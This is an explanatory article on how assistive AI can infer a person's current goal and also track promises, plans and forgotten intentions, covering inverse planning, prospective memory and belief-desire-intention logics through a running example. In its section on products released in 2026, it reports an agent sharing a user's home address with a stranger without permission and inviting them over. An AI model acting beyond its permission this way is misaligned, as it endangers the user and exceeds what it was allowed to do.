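# How assistive AI can model a person's commitments and plans, not only the current goal

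## What does an assistant miss if it knows only a person's current goal?

Assistive AI is software that helps a person get things done by answering questions, making suggestions or acting for them. To help without waiting for instructions, it has to work out what the person is trying to achieve from what they say and do, which researchers call goal inference. The current goal is often easy to infer, as when someone reaches for a kettle or types the name of a station into a search box. But current behaviour does not show everything that matters to a person, such as promises, plans for next week and things they meant to do but forgot. An assistant that doesn't account for these can do harm even when it infers the current goal correctly.

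Suppose Maya promised her father this morning that she would collect his prescription before the pharmacy closes at 18:00. At 17:20 she leaves work and heads towards the station. The assistant on her phone uses the time, her direction and her habit of taking the train home to infer, correctly, that she wants to catch a train, and it shows her the next departures. The train times save her a wait on the platform, but they also make her more likely to be on a train when the pharmacy closes. Without the assistant, she might have had a ten-minute wait and might have remembered the prescription during it.

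### From desire to obligation

People use words such as "desire" and "goal" loosely, and an assistant that treats them as synonyms will go wrong in the way just described. To desire something is just to want it. Maya wants to sit down, to have her dinner and for her father to be well, and she can want all of this at once without having decided anything. A goal is an outcome she is trying to bring about. At 17:20, her current goal is to be at home.

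An intention is a settled decision to do something, now or later, whereas a desire is only wanting to do it. The philosopher Alonso (2024) writes in *A Hybrid View of Commitment* that desire "settles nothing". A person may want to see a film tonight, know that the local cinema is showing it, and still stay at home with a novel, without anything being wrong with the desire. If they intended to see the film and nothing interfered, they would normally at least try to get to the cinema. A plan is an intention together with the steps that carry it out, such as leaving at 17:20, walking to the pharmacy, and then taking a later train.

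A commitment is an intention or promise that persists and constrains later choices until the person fulfils it, drops it for a reason or obtains release from it. How stubbornly does it persist? Alonso argues that someone who merely intends to do a thing will stick to it as long as no relevant new reason turns up, while a committed person sticks to it in the face of some such reasons too. On this view the rain and Maya's tired feet are real reasons to go straight home, and if she is committed they are not enough. (Michael Bratman, whose theory of intention supplies much of this vocabulary, uses the word more broadly and finds a kind of commitment in every intention.)

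Here, an obligation is a commitment that another person is entitled to see kept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) contrasts the duty not to harm, which we owe to everyone, with a promise, which we owe only to the person we promised. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described that person as gaining a "temporary authority or sovereignty" over the promiser's will in the matter. So Maya can't release herself from a promise to her father, but he can. Philosophers disagree about whether the obligation comes from speakers' power to bind themselves, from a social convention, or from the expectations that a promise creates. An assistant doesn't need to settle that dispute, but it does need to know that a second person has a say in whether the commitment can be dropped.

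A commitment doesn't have to show in behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) discusses what Donald Davidson called "pure intending", in which a person intends to do something but has taken no step towards it, like a reviewer who intends to write about a book but hasn't opened it. Inverse planning, a common form of goal inference, looks for the goal that would best explain a person's observed actions if they were planning towards it. Nothing Maya did at her desk gave a sign of her promise, so for most of the day there were no relevant actions to explain. Her first relevant action, at 17:20, was misleading. The evidence for the promise was in a conversation at breakfast.

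### Four reasons to walk towards the station

Even if the assistant has a record of that conversation, it cannot tell from her walk whether she has forgotten the promise, postponed it on purpose, changed her mind, or already kept it. Her walk would look the same to a bystander in each case, but each calls for different help.

If Maya has forgotten the errand, she would still go once reminded, so the assistant should remind her soon. Suppose the pharmacy is fifteen minutes' walk from the station (again an illustrative figure). A reminder at 17:25 would give her enough time to get there before it closes, but one at 17:50 would be too late. The message only needs to mention her promise and the closing time, and she can decide what to do next.

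Maya may instead have postponed the errand. Perhaps her father called at noon to say he has tablets until Thursday, and they agreed she would go tomorrow. She is still committed to going, so the assistant should move the reminder to tomorrow, when she may really forget, rather than delete it. It should speak up tonight only if it knows of a problem with the new plan, such as the pharmacy being closed tomorrow, because she would want to know while she can still go.

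A change of mind is harder to handle because the right response depends on what Maya has dropped. If she had planned to swim after work and no longer wanted to, the assistant should remove the swim from its list without comment. She can also decide on her own not to collect her father's prescription, but that does not release her from her promise to him. A good assistant would accept her decision and offer to help her tell him or find another way to get him the medicine. It would not argue with her or call him without her knowledge.

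The assistant should also be slow to conclude that Maya has changed her mind. People's preferences can be time-inconsistent, meaning that they reverse as the moment of choice approaches, without any new information. At breakfast Maya ranked the errand above an early train. With the station in view, she ranks the train first, and by nine in the evening she may be sorry. The assistant cannot tell from her walk whether this is such a reversal or a considered decision.

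She may instead have picked up the prescription at lunchtime and put it in her bag. Then she has kept her promise, and the assistant only needs to mark it as fulfilled. A reminder would be a small nuisance, though it might make her stop and check the bag.

Goal inference gives the same correct answer in all these cases, a train home, so more accuracy about the current goal would not help. The cases differ in what happened earlier in the day, such as the call at noon, a receipt from the pharmacy, or perhaps a message asking her brother to go. Without records of these events, an assistant will sometimes fail to raise a commitment that is due (a miss) and sometimes raise one that is not (a false alarm). Always speaking up would prevent misses but cause a false alarm whenever no commitment is due, while never speaking up would prevent false alarms but miss every commitment that is due.

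### Remembering at the right moment

Maya's promise is a delayed intention, one that she forms now and can act on only later. Psychologists use the term prospective memory for remembering to carry out a delayed intention at the right time or event. Retrospective memory is recalling past information when asked. If Maya asks her assistant what she told her father this morning and it finds the sentence, its retrospective memory works. But if she has forgotten the promise, she won't ask about it. An assistant could store every word she has spoken for a year, answer any question about them, and still let her board the train without reminding her of the promise.

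In prospective memory, a cue has to prompt recall, as a question does in retrospective memory. A cue is the event or time at which a delayed intention becomes due. Event-based cues are events such as Maya leaving the office, coming within sight of the pharmacy or seeing her father's name on the phone. Time-based cues are clock times or stretches of time, here the forty minutes between the end of work and 18:00. Maya's promise has both kinds of cue, and a sensible reminder uses them together, because going is easiest when she leaves the office and pointless after closing time.

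Xu, He and colleagues (2026) built an assistant on this idea in *ProMemAgent*, using wearable and mobile devices to record the day. Their examples are everyday ones, like Maya's. A person runs out of oat milk and later passes a grocery store, or has something to tell a colleague and later runs into them at work. They explain that the scene in which an intention arises may have little in common with the scene in which it falls due. An empty carton in a kitchen does not look like a street with a shop, so a search through memory for moments that resemble the present one can easily miss the kitchen. In the same way, a search based on the station Maya sees at 17:20 could miss her breakfast conversation about tablets.

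Xu and colleagues set three conditions for when such an assistant should speak: the person has formed the intention, it remains unresolved, and the person can act on it now. These work well when Maya has forgotten the prescription, because all three hold, and when it is already in her bag, because nothing remains unresolved. They also exclude a case outside the four above, in which her father mentioned the prescription but Maya never agreed to fetch it. But if she has put the errand off until tomorrow, all three conditions still hold, since she could act on it tonight. An assistant that applied them literally would interrupt her.

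The benchmark the same researchers wrote to test their system has a similar gap. In some of its timelines, an event resolves the intention before the moment of decision, and in others no intention arises or no opportunity to act comes up. It has no separate variant for someone who deliberately postponed the task or decided against it, so an assistant could do well on the benchmark and still pester people who had done either.

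### The assistance game

Researchers often use a model called an assistance game to reason precisely about helping. A person and a machine act in the same setting and share the person's objective, but only the person knows what it is. The machine succeeds only as far as that objective is met, so it has reason to treat the person's actions as evidence about the objective, and to ask or hold back when the evidence is weak. When Maya turns towards the station, the machine raises its estimate of how much she values an early train. In the game's usual form, the person's objective is fixed. A modeller can include the prescription in it as an outcome that Maya values above getting home early, but the usual form has no separate place for the act of promising, her father's power to release her, or an objective that changes between morning and evening. The model also assumes that the person knows the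 objective, and at 17:20 Maya has forgotten part of it. Her walk is therefore rather poor evidence of what she wants, although it is good evidence of what is on her mind.

### Assistants on sale since autumn 2026

An assistant that only answers questions can leave users to keep track of their own promises, but two products released in autumn 2026 are claimed to do more. Meta launched Muse for adults in the United States on September 8, according to Ortutay's (2026) Associated Press report, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*. According to Meta's announcement, *Introducing Muse*, the agent turns long-term goals into action plans, continues longer tasks while the app is closed, and contacts the user again if the situation changes or a step requires their consent. Meta also states that Muse can make suggestions unprompted and "act on details that person only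 mentioned once". A fair test of that claim would be whether Muse acts on a prescription the user mentioned once, at breakfast. Meta says Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or buying something, and that users can tell it to forget particular things it has learned.

OpenAI followed on September 29 with Dots, which its *Introducing dots* presents as "always-on agents built to handle everything". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told developers they could delegate work to a dot as they would to "a high agency engineer or a chief of staff", according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. A fair part of a chief of staff's job is keeping track of what the boss has promised, and to whom. On December 2 the company extended Dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. Its announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*,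 describes assistants that "can take on ongoing responsibilities" and find ways to help before the user asks. In one example, a dot spots a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event the user is organising and helps to rearrange the shifts.

TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) relays OpenAI's account of an early tester who had forgotten to send an invoice. His dot noticed, prepared the invoice, and sent it once he had approved. The dot handled the forgotten task properly and left the decision to him. But this is a single case chosen by the company selling the product, and it doesn't show how many forgotten invoices other dots overlooked, or how many they brought up after the client had paid.

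The same article reports a worse episode with Muse, which gave a user's home address to someone on Facebook Marketplace without permission and invited them over. This can be read as a more serious version of Maya's train, in which the agent pursues the current task and overlooks a standing wish that the person had no reason to repeat.

Xu and colleagues point to a narrower limit. They write that Muse and Dots follow up on people's goals over time but largely rely on users to state those goals. They also cite work in which language models struggled to act reliably on delayed intentions as the context grew longer. If they are right about the products, Maya could get help with the prescription by telling her assistant about it, but she would have to remember to do that at breakfast as well as telling her father.

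## How does inverse planning infer what a person is trying to do now?

Inverse planning infers a person's goal from their actions, the reverse of ordinary planning, which works from a goal to actions. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) describes a woman walking down a street who suddenly stops, turns and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind about where to go, or finished an errand that nobody noticed, such as posting a letter. She may also be taking an erratic route to her original destination. People weigh explanations like these without effort. The paper proposes a formula for how they do it, and engineers have since built assistants on the same idea.

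### Bayes' rule for goals

The observer needs a list of possible goals and an estimate of how likely each one was to begin with. The observer also needs to estimate how likely a person with each goal would be to act as this person did. Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability, combines these estimates:

P(g | a) = P(a | g) × P(g) / Σ P(a | g′) × P(g′)

Here g is a possible goal and a is the action the observer sees. P(g) is the prior, the probability of the goal before the observer sees the action. P(a | g) is the likelihood, the probability that someone with goal g would take action a. P(g | a) is the posterior, the probability of the goal after the observer sees the action. Σ means a sum over every goal g′ on the list, and dividing by this sum makes the posteriors add up to 1. When the person acts again, the observer repeats the calculation with the old posterior as the new prior.

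The likelihood has to come from a theory of how people act. If people always took the best action, a single wrong turn would rule out a goal for good. Baker and colleagues assumed instead that people are Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they choose better actions more often than worse ones:

P(a | g) = exp(−β × C(a, g)) / Σ exp(−β × C(a′, g))

C(a, g) is the expected time, number of steps or effort needed to reach goal g if the person starts with action a. The exponential function, exp, turns a higher C into a smaller number. The sum includes every action a′ the person could take. β (beta) sets how reliably the person chooses well. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always take the action with the lowest C.

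Researchers still use this pair of formulas. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) applies them to shared autonomy, in which a person and a machine steer something together. Its cost depends on the angle between the person's input and the best direction to each goal. The researchers calibrated the model on 1,968 cursor movements with known goals.

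### Maya's turn towards the station

Maya's assistant can apply the formulas at 17:20, when she leaves work and turns towards the station. All numbers in this example are illustrative. The assistant uses her usual evenings to set priors of 0.85 for going home, 0.10 for the gym and 0.05 for the pharmacy. It also has the travel time to each destination after a turn in either direction, and it sets β at 0.5 per minute.

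| Possible goal | Prior | Minutes if she turns towards the station | Minutes if she turns away | Probability of her turn | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 0.85 | 10 | 14 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Gym | 0.10 | 12 | 12 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Pharmacy | 0.05 | 9 | 5 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

The minutes for home cover only the walk to the train, because the ride takes equally long either way and only the difference between the two directions affects the result. If Maya is going home, turning towards the station saves her four minutes. With β at 0.5, that makes the turn exp(0.5 × 4), or about 7.4, times as likely as the alternative, with a probability of 0.88. If she is going to the gym, which is equally far either way, the turn has a probability of 0.50. If she is going to the pharmacy, the turn wastes four minutes and has a probability of 0.12.

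Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.749 for home, 0.050 for the gym and 0.006 for the pharmacy. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.805, gives posteriors of about 0.93, 0.06 and 0.01. The choice of β makes little difference here because most of the assistant's confidence comes from Maya's habits. The posterior for home would be 0.88 with a β of 0.1 and 0.94 with a β of 2.

Her turn also distinguishes some goals better than others. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) uses the term "Critical Decision Points" for situations in which people with different goals would act differently, so their next move helps distinguish those goals. The corner outside Maya's office is one for home and the pharmacy, which lie in opposite directions. Her turn there is much less useful for distinguishing either of them from the gym.

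The model correctly infers that Maya is going home, but it does not represent whether she has promised to go to the pharmacy. Suppose the assistant had heard her talk to her father at breakfast and raised the prior for the pharmacy to 0.60, leaving 0.34 for home and 0.06 for the gym. Her turn would then lower the probability of the pharmacy to 0.18 and raise that of home to 0.75, and each further step towards the station would lower the pharmacy's probability again. These estimates of where she is going are correct, but her promise is still as binding as it was at breakfast.

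### Changes of goal and errands on the way

Baker and colleagues tested their formula against human observers. In their first experiment, 16 people watched dots move through simple mazes with three marked goals. The instructions described the dots as intelligent aliens. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. The researchers then compared the average ratings with the predictions of several versions of the model.

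A version with a single fixed goal correlated with the ratings at 0.82, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When the researchers let the goal change, the correlation rose to 0.97. A crude rule that looked only at the dot's latest movement did almost as well, at 0.96. The rule failed mainly where earlier movements mattered. If a dot had moved around a wall instead of through a gap in it, people inferred that it probably wasn't heading for the goal beyond the gap, and they remembered this when its latest steps were ambiguous.

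The version with a single fixed goal did even worse when another 16 people saw a whole path and judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point. Its correlation with their judgements fell to 0.57, against 0.95 for the version with changing goals. A third experiment tested subgoals, which are stops on the way to a final goal. In it, 23 people saw a dot's past routes and predicted its next one. A version with subgoals reached a correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.54 for the version with changing goals and no correlation for the single fixed goal. These figures measure how closely the model matches people's judgements about dots in mazes, not how often people are right about each other.

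This last version infers subgoals from detours. In the paper's example, a commuter regularly goes a few blocks out of the way at the same spot, which suggests a purpose such as buying groceries. The pharmacy stop Maya promised to make on her way home could also be a subgoal, but she is walking straight to the station and hasn't begun the errand, so there is no detour to infer it from.

### People who plan only a few steps ahead

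The Boltzmann model treats every departure from the best route as random noise, but many real mistakes happen because people don't think far enough ahead. Using the model also takes far too much computation outside small settings, because the observer has to solve the whole planning problem for each goal in advance to know how good each action is.

In 2020, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues addressed both problems with an algorithm called Sequential Inverse Plan Search, described in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*. They assumed that a person considers a limited number of future situations, acts on the resulting partial plan, and plans again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The limit varies at random, so that very long plans are rare.

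The algorithm starts with a set of equally weighted guesses, each pairing a possible goal with a partial plan for reaching it. After each action, it extends any plan that doesn't yet reach the present moment, then lowers the weight of guesses whose predictions match poorly with what the observer saw. When a few guesses hold nearly all the weight, it drops the weakest and copies the strongest. It can also bring back a goal that it dropped too early, or redo a plan from the point where the person departed from it. The probability of a goal is the combined weight of the guesses that share it.

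MIT CSAIL's article *Building machines that better understand human goals* explains this inference with the example of watching a friend cook. You guess the next few steps, perhaps heating the oven and making dough, and keep only the guesses that fit what your friend does. Once you see dough, you can forget about soup and consider whether apples or pecans come next. Vikash Mansinghka, one of the CSAIL researchers, said that to infer someone's goals, "you don't need to think further ahead than they do".

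The researchers tested the algorithm on simulated tasks. In a maze game, a player tries to reach one of three gems behind locked doors and can use each key only once. Three quarters of the way through, the algorithm ranked the true goal first in 74% of cases, compared with 33% for an older method that solved the whole problem beforehand. The older method also averaged 154 seconds per step in this game, compared with 0.86 for the new algorithm. At the same point, the new algorithm was more accurate in a block puzzle with five possible words (91% to 56%) and a simulated computer intrusion with twenty possible goals (87% to 5%). The older method was more accurate in a simple taxi game (92% to 67%). It also outperformed the new algorithm at that stage of the harder tasks when the researchers gave it the paths in advance, which would be impossible for a working assistant.

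A small comparison with eight people suggests that the new assumption is closer to how humans infer each other's goals. On ten paths, most of which contained mistakes, the algorithm's estimates had a correlation of 0.89 with the people's estimates, compared with 0.51 for the older method with its advance view.

This kind of model could help Maya if she set off for the pharmacy without a form she needed there. The assistant could infer where she was going even though her plan was about to fail. If she walked to the station because she had forgotten about the pharmacy, the assistant could not infer that she had forgotten unless it could model mistaken goals as well as mistaken plans.

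### Helping before the goal is clear

A person at home could have far more goals than a person in a maze with three gems. *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) describes a helper for simulated homes with more than 600 possible goals, such as laying a table for two or putting four apples in the fridge. Checking every goal after every action would be slow, so a neural network trained on examples of household tasks suggests twenty goals that fit what has changed in the home so far. A planner predicts the person's next steps for each of these goals, and the helper rejects a goal if the person then does something the planner didn't predict for it.

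While several goals are still possible, the helper looks for a smaller task that would be useful for many of them. It weighs the time this would save against its own effort and the disturbance to the home. If it can tell that someone is laying a table but not which table, it hands them the plates instead of guessing where to put them. In a trial with ten people, this helper sped up the work more than two simpler helpers did.

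### Adding what the person says

People often make their goals clearer by talking, though what they say can be ambiguous too. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents CLIPS, a system that infers a person's goal from both their speech and their actions. CLIPS assumes that the person makes a joint plan, covering their own steps and those they want the assistant to take, and carries out their own part Boltzmann-rationally. It also assumes that they sometimes mention a few important steps, because describing the whole plan would take too long.

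CLIPS infers a person's goal by computing a joint plan for each possible goal, then updating that goal's probability based on what the person did and said. Given a step such as "hand me the red key", written in a simple code, a language model estimates how likely someone who meant that step would be to use the person's words. Bayes' rule combines these estimates with the other evidence, so the language model doesn't choose the goal. CLIPS leaves its own actions out of the evidence because an assistant that had not yet moved might otherwise infer that the person's goal required no help.

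Suppose Maya asks her phone "How late is it open?" as she turns towards the station. The probability of this question might be 0.01 if she is going home, 0.2 if she is going to the gym and 0.3 if she is going to the pharmacy. Multiplying these by the earlier posteriors and rescaling gives about 0.39 for home, 0.52 for the gym and 0.09 for the pharmacy. The pharmacy is the least likely, even though it fits her question best, because her habits and direction count against it.

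CLIPS then has to act while still uncertain about the person's goal. For each action it could take, it estimates the remaining cost of reaching every possible goal, averages these costs, weighted by the goals' probabilities, and takes the action with the lowest average. In one test problem, a player asked for a red door when there were two. CLIPS opened the one that led to both of the gems the player might have wanted. By the same reasoning, an assistant might show Maya the closing times of both the gym and the pharmacy, because an extra line takes her very little effort to read.

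The researchers tested CLIPS on 30 problems in a version of the maze game with four gems and 25 in a simulated home. They also recruited 100 people in the United States, who each chose the likely goals and the best way to help in 15 of the maze problems. The table gives the results for the maze game. Precision is the share of an assistant's chosen steps that were correct, and recall is the share of the correct steps that it chose.

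| Method | Probability given to the true goal | Precision | Recall | Length of plan compared with CLIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Human participants | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 | – |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.26 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 1.68 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 | – |

CLIPS also agreed closely with the participants' average judgements, with correlations of 0.93 for goals and 0.96 for ways of helping. In the simulated home, it gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 from words alone and 0.25 from actions alone.

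Combining words with actions clearly helped, but the size of the advantage depends partly on the test problems, many of which the researchers deliberately made ambiguous. When they measured how much time CLIPS saved, a program played the person. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, worked from a single picture of each problem, so its poor score is weak evidence about current models. The researchers acknowledge that CLIPS checks every possible goal, which becomes impractical when there are many, and that it can't ask questions when it is unsure.

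### Newer systems

Two later systems also infer a person's goal before helping, but they do so differently. *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents FISER, which infers the goal with a small trained neural network instead of inverting a planner. In the paper's main example, a robot sees a woman who is tidying a room put several books in a box. She then asks it, "Could you pass that from the sofa?" FISER first infers that she wants a book from the sofa, then plans how to fetch it. An optional earlier stage infers which part of her overall plan she wants help with, here getting all the books into the box.

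The HandMeThat benchmark, used to test FISER, has requests at four levels of difficulty. The easiest are unambiguous, and the hardest remain ambiguous even to someone who has watched everything the person did. Without the optional stage, FISER succeeded in 64.5% of cases on average, ranging from 89% at the easiest level to 43% at the hardest. A similar network that went straight from the request to actions scored 78% at the easiest level and 38% at the hardest. Adding the optional stage, which makes the person's plan explicit, raised FISER's score at the hardest level to 51% but lowered it at the easiest to 72%.

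FISER did better than people on the two hardest levels, where people scored 40% and 30%. Its advantage probably came from training on the benchmark's own examples, from which it could learn what the simulated person tends to want. GPT-4 Turbo improved on the three ambiguous levels when the researchers prompted it to infer the person's intention first. It still scored only 36% on the second level, but it is several generations behind today's models.

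*Proactive Assistance Agent with Online Goal Recognition* (Shen, Hu and Zhang, 2026) stays closer to classical inverse planning. Its helper watches another agent cross a set of locked rooms to reach a goal. The helper divides the task into subtasks, such as picking up a key or opening a door, and updates the probability of each goal based on which subtask the agent seems to be working on. For each subtask it could do itself, the helper calculates how many steps the agent would save under each goal, then averages these savings, weighted by the goals' probabilities. It does the subtask with the largest average saving. In one example, opening a blue door early shortens the agent's route from 17 steps to 11.

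Over 500 simulated tasks, the agent needed 40 steps on average without help, and the helper saved it 13.7. An otherwise identical helper that always treated all goals as equally likely saved 10.1. A helper could therefore provide about three quarters of the benefit without inferring the goal, by choosing help that suited many goals. A third helper, which settled on one goal as soon as it seemed likely enough and never reconsidered, saved 12 steps. It fell furthest behind the first helper when there were many goals, because the agent often walked past one on its way to another.

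The agent in these tests was a program that planned its route optimally. When Shen and colleagues made half of its moves random, to imitate a less predictable person, their helper still cut the average task from 144 steps to 76. But the helper that did not infer goals cut it to 78. Goal inference adds little when behaviour is that erratic, although both helpers nearly halved the number of steps.

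### What these models take for granted

All the calculations above need a list of goals. A goal missing from the list has a probability of zero, whatever the person does. If Maya's assistant had listed only home and the gym, it would not have considered the pharmacy even if she had walked up to the pharmacy door. Recent work tries to remove this restriction. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) uses a separate step to find the likely goals in each new situation before the robot infers which one the person has. The helper in *MindZero* (2026) has to come up with its own hypotheses after each action instead of choosing from a list. It also has to time its help well, since little is left to help with if it infers the goal late, and an early mistake can do harm. Such a system could include Maya's errand among its hypotheses, but nothing it could observe in the street at 17:20 would suggest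 that errand.

Most of these models also assume that a person has one goal at a time. The probabilities of the goals have to add up to 1, so evidence that Maya is catching a train counts against the pharmacy, even though she could go to the pharmacy first and take a later train. Subgoals relax this assumption a little, as does FISER, in which a goal can have several parts, but those parts all belong to the task the person is doing now. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) criticises goal-inference assistants for helping only with the current task and not trying to predict future goals. It adds that they ignore habits, so they couldn't predict a regular 8 a.m. coffee from the time of day. Habits are fairly easy to include in the prior, as in Maya's case. A promise she has made only once is harder to include, because there is no pattern to learn from.

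Finally, these systems usually treat the goal as fixed for the whole episode. Shen and colleagues define the problem this way, and Wan and colleagues draw the person's goal at the start of each task and keep it fixed. That is reasonable for a task that lasts a few minutes, but Maya's day runs from breakfast to evening. An assistant could instead use Baker and colleagues' earlier method, which allows the goal to change. If Maya walked towards the pharmacy for two minutes and then turned back to the station, the assistant would correctly infer that her goal had changed. But in that model, an abandoned goal no longer affects what the person will do. The assistant would stop taking the pharmacy into account whether Maya's father had released her, she had forgotten, or her preferences were time-inconsistent.

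## What makes a commitment different from a strong preference?

The simplest way to add Maya's promise to a goal-inference model is to treat it as a strong preference. The assistant would assign the prescription a high value, compare it with the value of an early train, and expect Maya to choose whichever has the higher value. Some philosophers have defended a similar view of intention. *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?* (Mintoff, 2022) describes Robert Audi's account, on which someone who adopts an intention to mow a lawn comes to want that more than anything else they could do. This view has the advantage of explaining intentions using only beliefs and desires, but Mintoff doubts that it works, partly because of what it implies about new information and reconsideration.

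People usually think a commitment matters most when the person would now rather do something else. At 17:20, for example, Maya might remember the prescription but now want the early train more. If being committed to the errand only meant wanting it most, her commitment would have ended as soon as her preference changed.

### Plans that limit later choices

Michael Bratman argued in his 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* that intentions are a separate state of mind with rules of their own. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) used the theory to design a software agent in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*. They argued that people and robots, unlike an agent with unlimited computing power, can't work out their best action afresh at every moment. Thinking takes time, and the longer it takes, the more likely the world is to change in the meantime. People and robots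 therefore need to settle some questions in advance and leave them settled.

Suppose Maya remembers her promise all day. On Bratman's theory, her intention affects her thinking long before she sets off. She treats the errand as settled, so she doesn't reconsider it each time she thinks about her evening. She has to work out how to reach the pharmacy before it closes, but she can leave the details until later. When a colleague suggests a drink at 17:30, she can turn it down without weighing it against the errand, because it would make her miss closing time. She can also build on the plan by telling her father that he will have his tablets tonight. If she only had a strong preference for the errand, she would weigh the drink against it and choose the drink if it appealed to her more.

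Plans also have to be consistent with one another, meaning that a person could carry them all out if their beliefs were true. Bratman and colleagues give the example of someone who plans to buy a book and to spend all her cash on lunch. The two plans are consistent until she decides to pay for the book in cash, since she could use a card. Desires don't have to meet this standard. In an example from Malle and Knobe's *The Distinction between Desire and Intention* (2001), someone can want to attend a talk and to go running, both at three o'clock, without making a mistake, but it would be a mistake to intend to do both.

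No one can foresee everything, so some new information should prompt an agent to reconsider a decision. Bratman and colleagues give their agent a "filter override", a set of conditions under which it will weigh an option that conflicts with its plans. These conditions are hard to set well because an agent that reconsiders too readily wastes time confirming plans it was right to keep, while one that rarely reconsiders will stick to plans it would have changed if it had thought about them. Researchers call such designs belief-desire-intention (BDI) architectures because the agent stores its intentions separately from its beliefs and desires.

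Bratman's requirements describe how a rational planner should think, and people don't always meet them. Bratman (2016) asks why they should, conceding that it can sometimes seem better to pursue one's ends through inconsistent intentions. People also make conflicting plans because they haven't noticed the conflict. If an assistant assumed Maya's plans were consistent, it might conclude from her plan to catch a train that she had given up the errand. But she may still plan to do both and not have compared the times.

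### When an agent may drop a goal

Bratman's theory says that plans should be fairly stable, but not exactly when an agent may abandon one. Cohen and Levesque (1990) tried to state the conditions in formal logic in *Intention is choice with commitment*. They built their account on the persistent goal, which has this definition:

P-GOAL(x, p) = GOAL(x, LATER p) ∧ BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p), ¬GOAL(x, LATER p))

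Here x is the agent and p is a state of affairs, such as Maya's father having his tablets. GOAL stands for what the agent aims at, and BEL for what the agent believes. The symbols ¬, ∧ and ∨ mean "not", "and" and "or", and □¬p means p will never be true. BEFORE(q, r) means q comes true before r does.

Maya has a persistent goal if she aims for her father to have his tablets, believes that he doesn't have them yet, and will keep this aim at least until she believes either that he has them or that he never will. Rain and tired feet are therefore not enough for her to drop it. Cohen and Levesque then define an intention to act as a persistent goal of having done the action, believing just beforehand that one was about to do it. The belief condition excludes accidents. If a colleague slipped the tablets into Maya's bag and she carried them home without knowing, her father would get them, but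 she would not have carried out her intention to bring them.

Suppose the doctor changes the prescription and Maya's father tells her not to bother. He doesn't have the old tablets but could still get them, so under the definition she would keep walking to the pharmacy. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, call such an agent "fanatically committed". Cohen and Levesque also allow a relativised commitment, which the agent may drop when it believes that another specified condition holds. For Maya, that condition could be that her father no longer wants the tablets.

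Van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020) object in *Intention as Commitment toward Time* that Cohen and Levesque do not analyse the "other reasons" for dropping a goal. This is a serious gap for anyone designing an assistant, because everyday commitments often end through a release, an emergency or a change of mind. A designer can add such reasons to Cohen and Levesque's logic, but it gives no help in choosing them. It also does not account for forgetting. At 17:20 Maya believes neither that her father has his tablets nor that he can never get them, so by the definition she should still be pursuing the goal, but she is walking the other way.

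Van Zee and colleagues add that the theory is very complicated, and that one textbook calls it "the road to hell". Later BDI logics generally treated intention as basic instead of defining it in terms of goals and beliefs.

### Commitments with a time attached

An agent can keep a goal and still act on it too late. Van Zee and colleagues illustrate this with Bobby, an imaginary household robot. Bobby's first version always switches to its newest order, so it never finishes anything. After an update, it puts off buying food until the last moment, is delayed by an open bridge, and reaches the shop minutes after closing time. A third version keeps to its schedule but can't rearrange it. It starts three hours of cleaning at noon, so it misses the shopping it had agreed to do at two.

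Their solution is to store each intention as a pair (a, t), where a is an action and t is the time for it. A database holds these pairs alongside the agent's beliefs, and the database is coherent if the agent can regard all the intended actions as possible together. The agent can intend an action without believing that the conditions for it will hold, as long as it doesn't believe that they won't. Maya's assistant could therefore store, for example, (collect prescription, 17:40) without checking that the tablets are in stock. If it learned that the pharmacy had closed early, it would have to revise the entry.

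The database also has to separate beliefs that depend on a plan from beliefs that don't. Van Zee and colleagues recall a problem that Drew McDermott described in 1982, in which Dudley sees Nell tied to a railway track and plans to rescue her. Because Dudley expects the plan to succeed, he stops believing that Nell is in danger. He then has no reason for the plan and drops it, which puts her back in danger, and the cycle repeats. An assistant could make the same mistake by assuming that Maya will collect the prescription, concluding that her father won't run out, and deleting the reminder.

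But coherence doesn't determine which of two conflicting intentions should survive. In the revision rule that van Zee and colleagues work through, the newest intention takes priority if it is feasible, and the agent then keeps as many older ones as it can, starting with the earliest. When Bobby learns that it can afford food or cleaning equipment but not both, it keeps the food because that purchase comes first. If Maya decided at 17:20 to catch a train at 17:35, under the same rule she would keep the train and drop the pharmacy, which would make her schedule coherent but break her promise.

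### Two restaurants on a grid

These theories were written for ideal agents, so they don't establish whether ordinary people commit themselves without being asked to. In *Intention beyond desire*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested this with simple computer games. Players steered a hungry character across a 15-by-15 grid to either of two equally good restaurants. Their instructions were to arrive in as few steps as possible, with no mention of intention or commitment. The researchers compared the players with a Boltzmann-rational program that sought reward from both restaurants and never committed to either.

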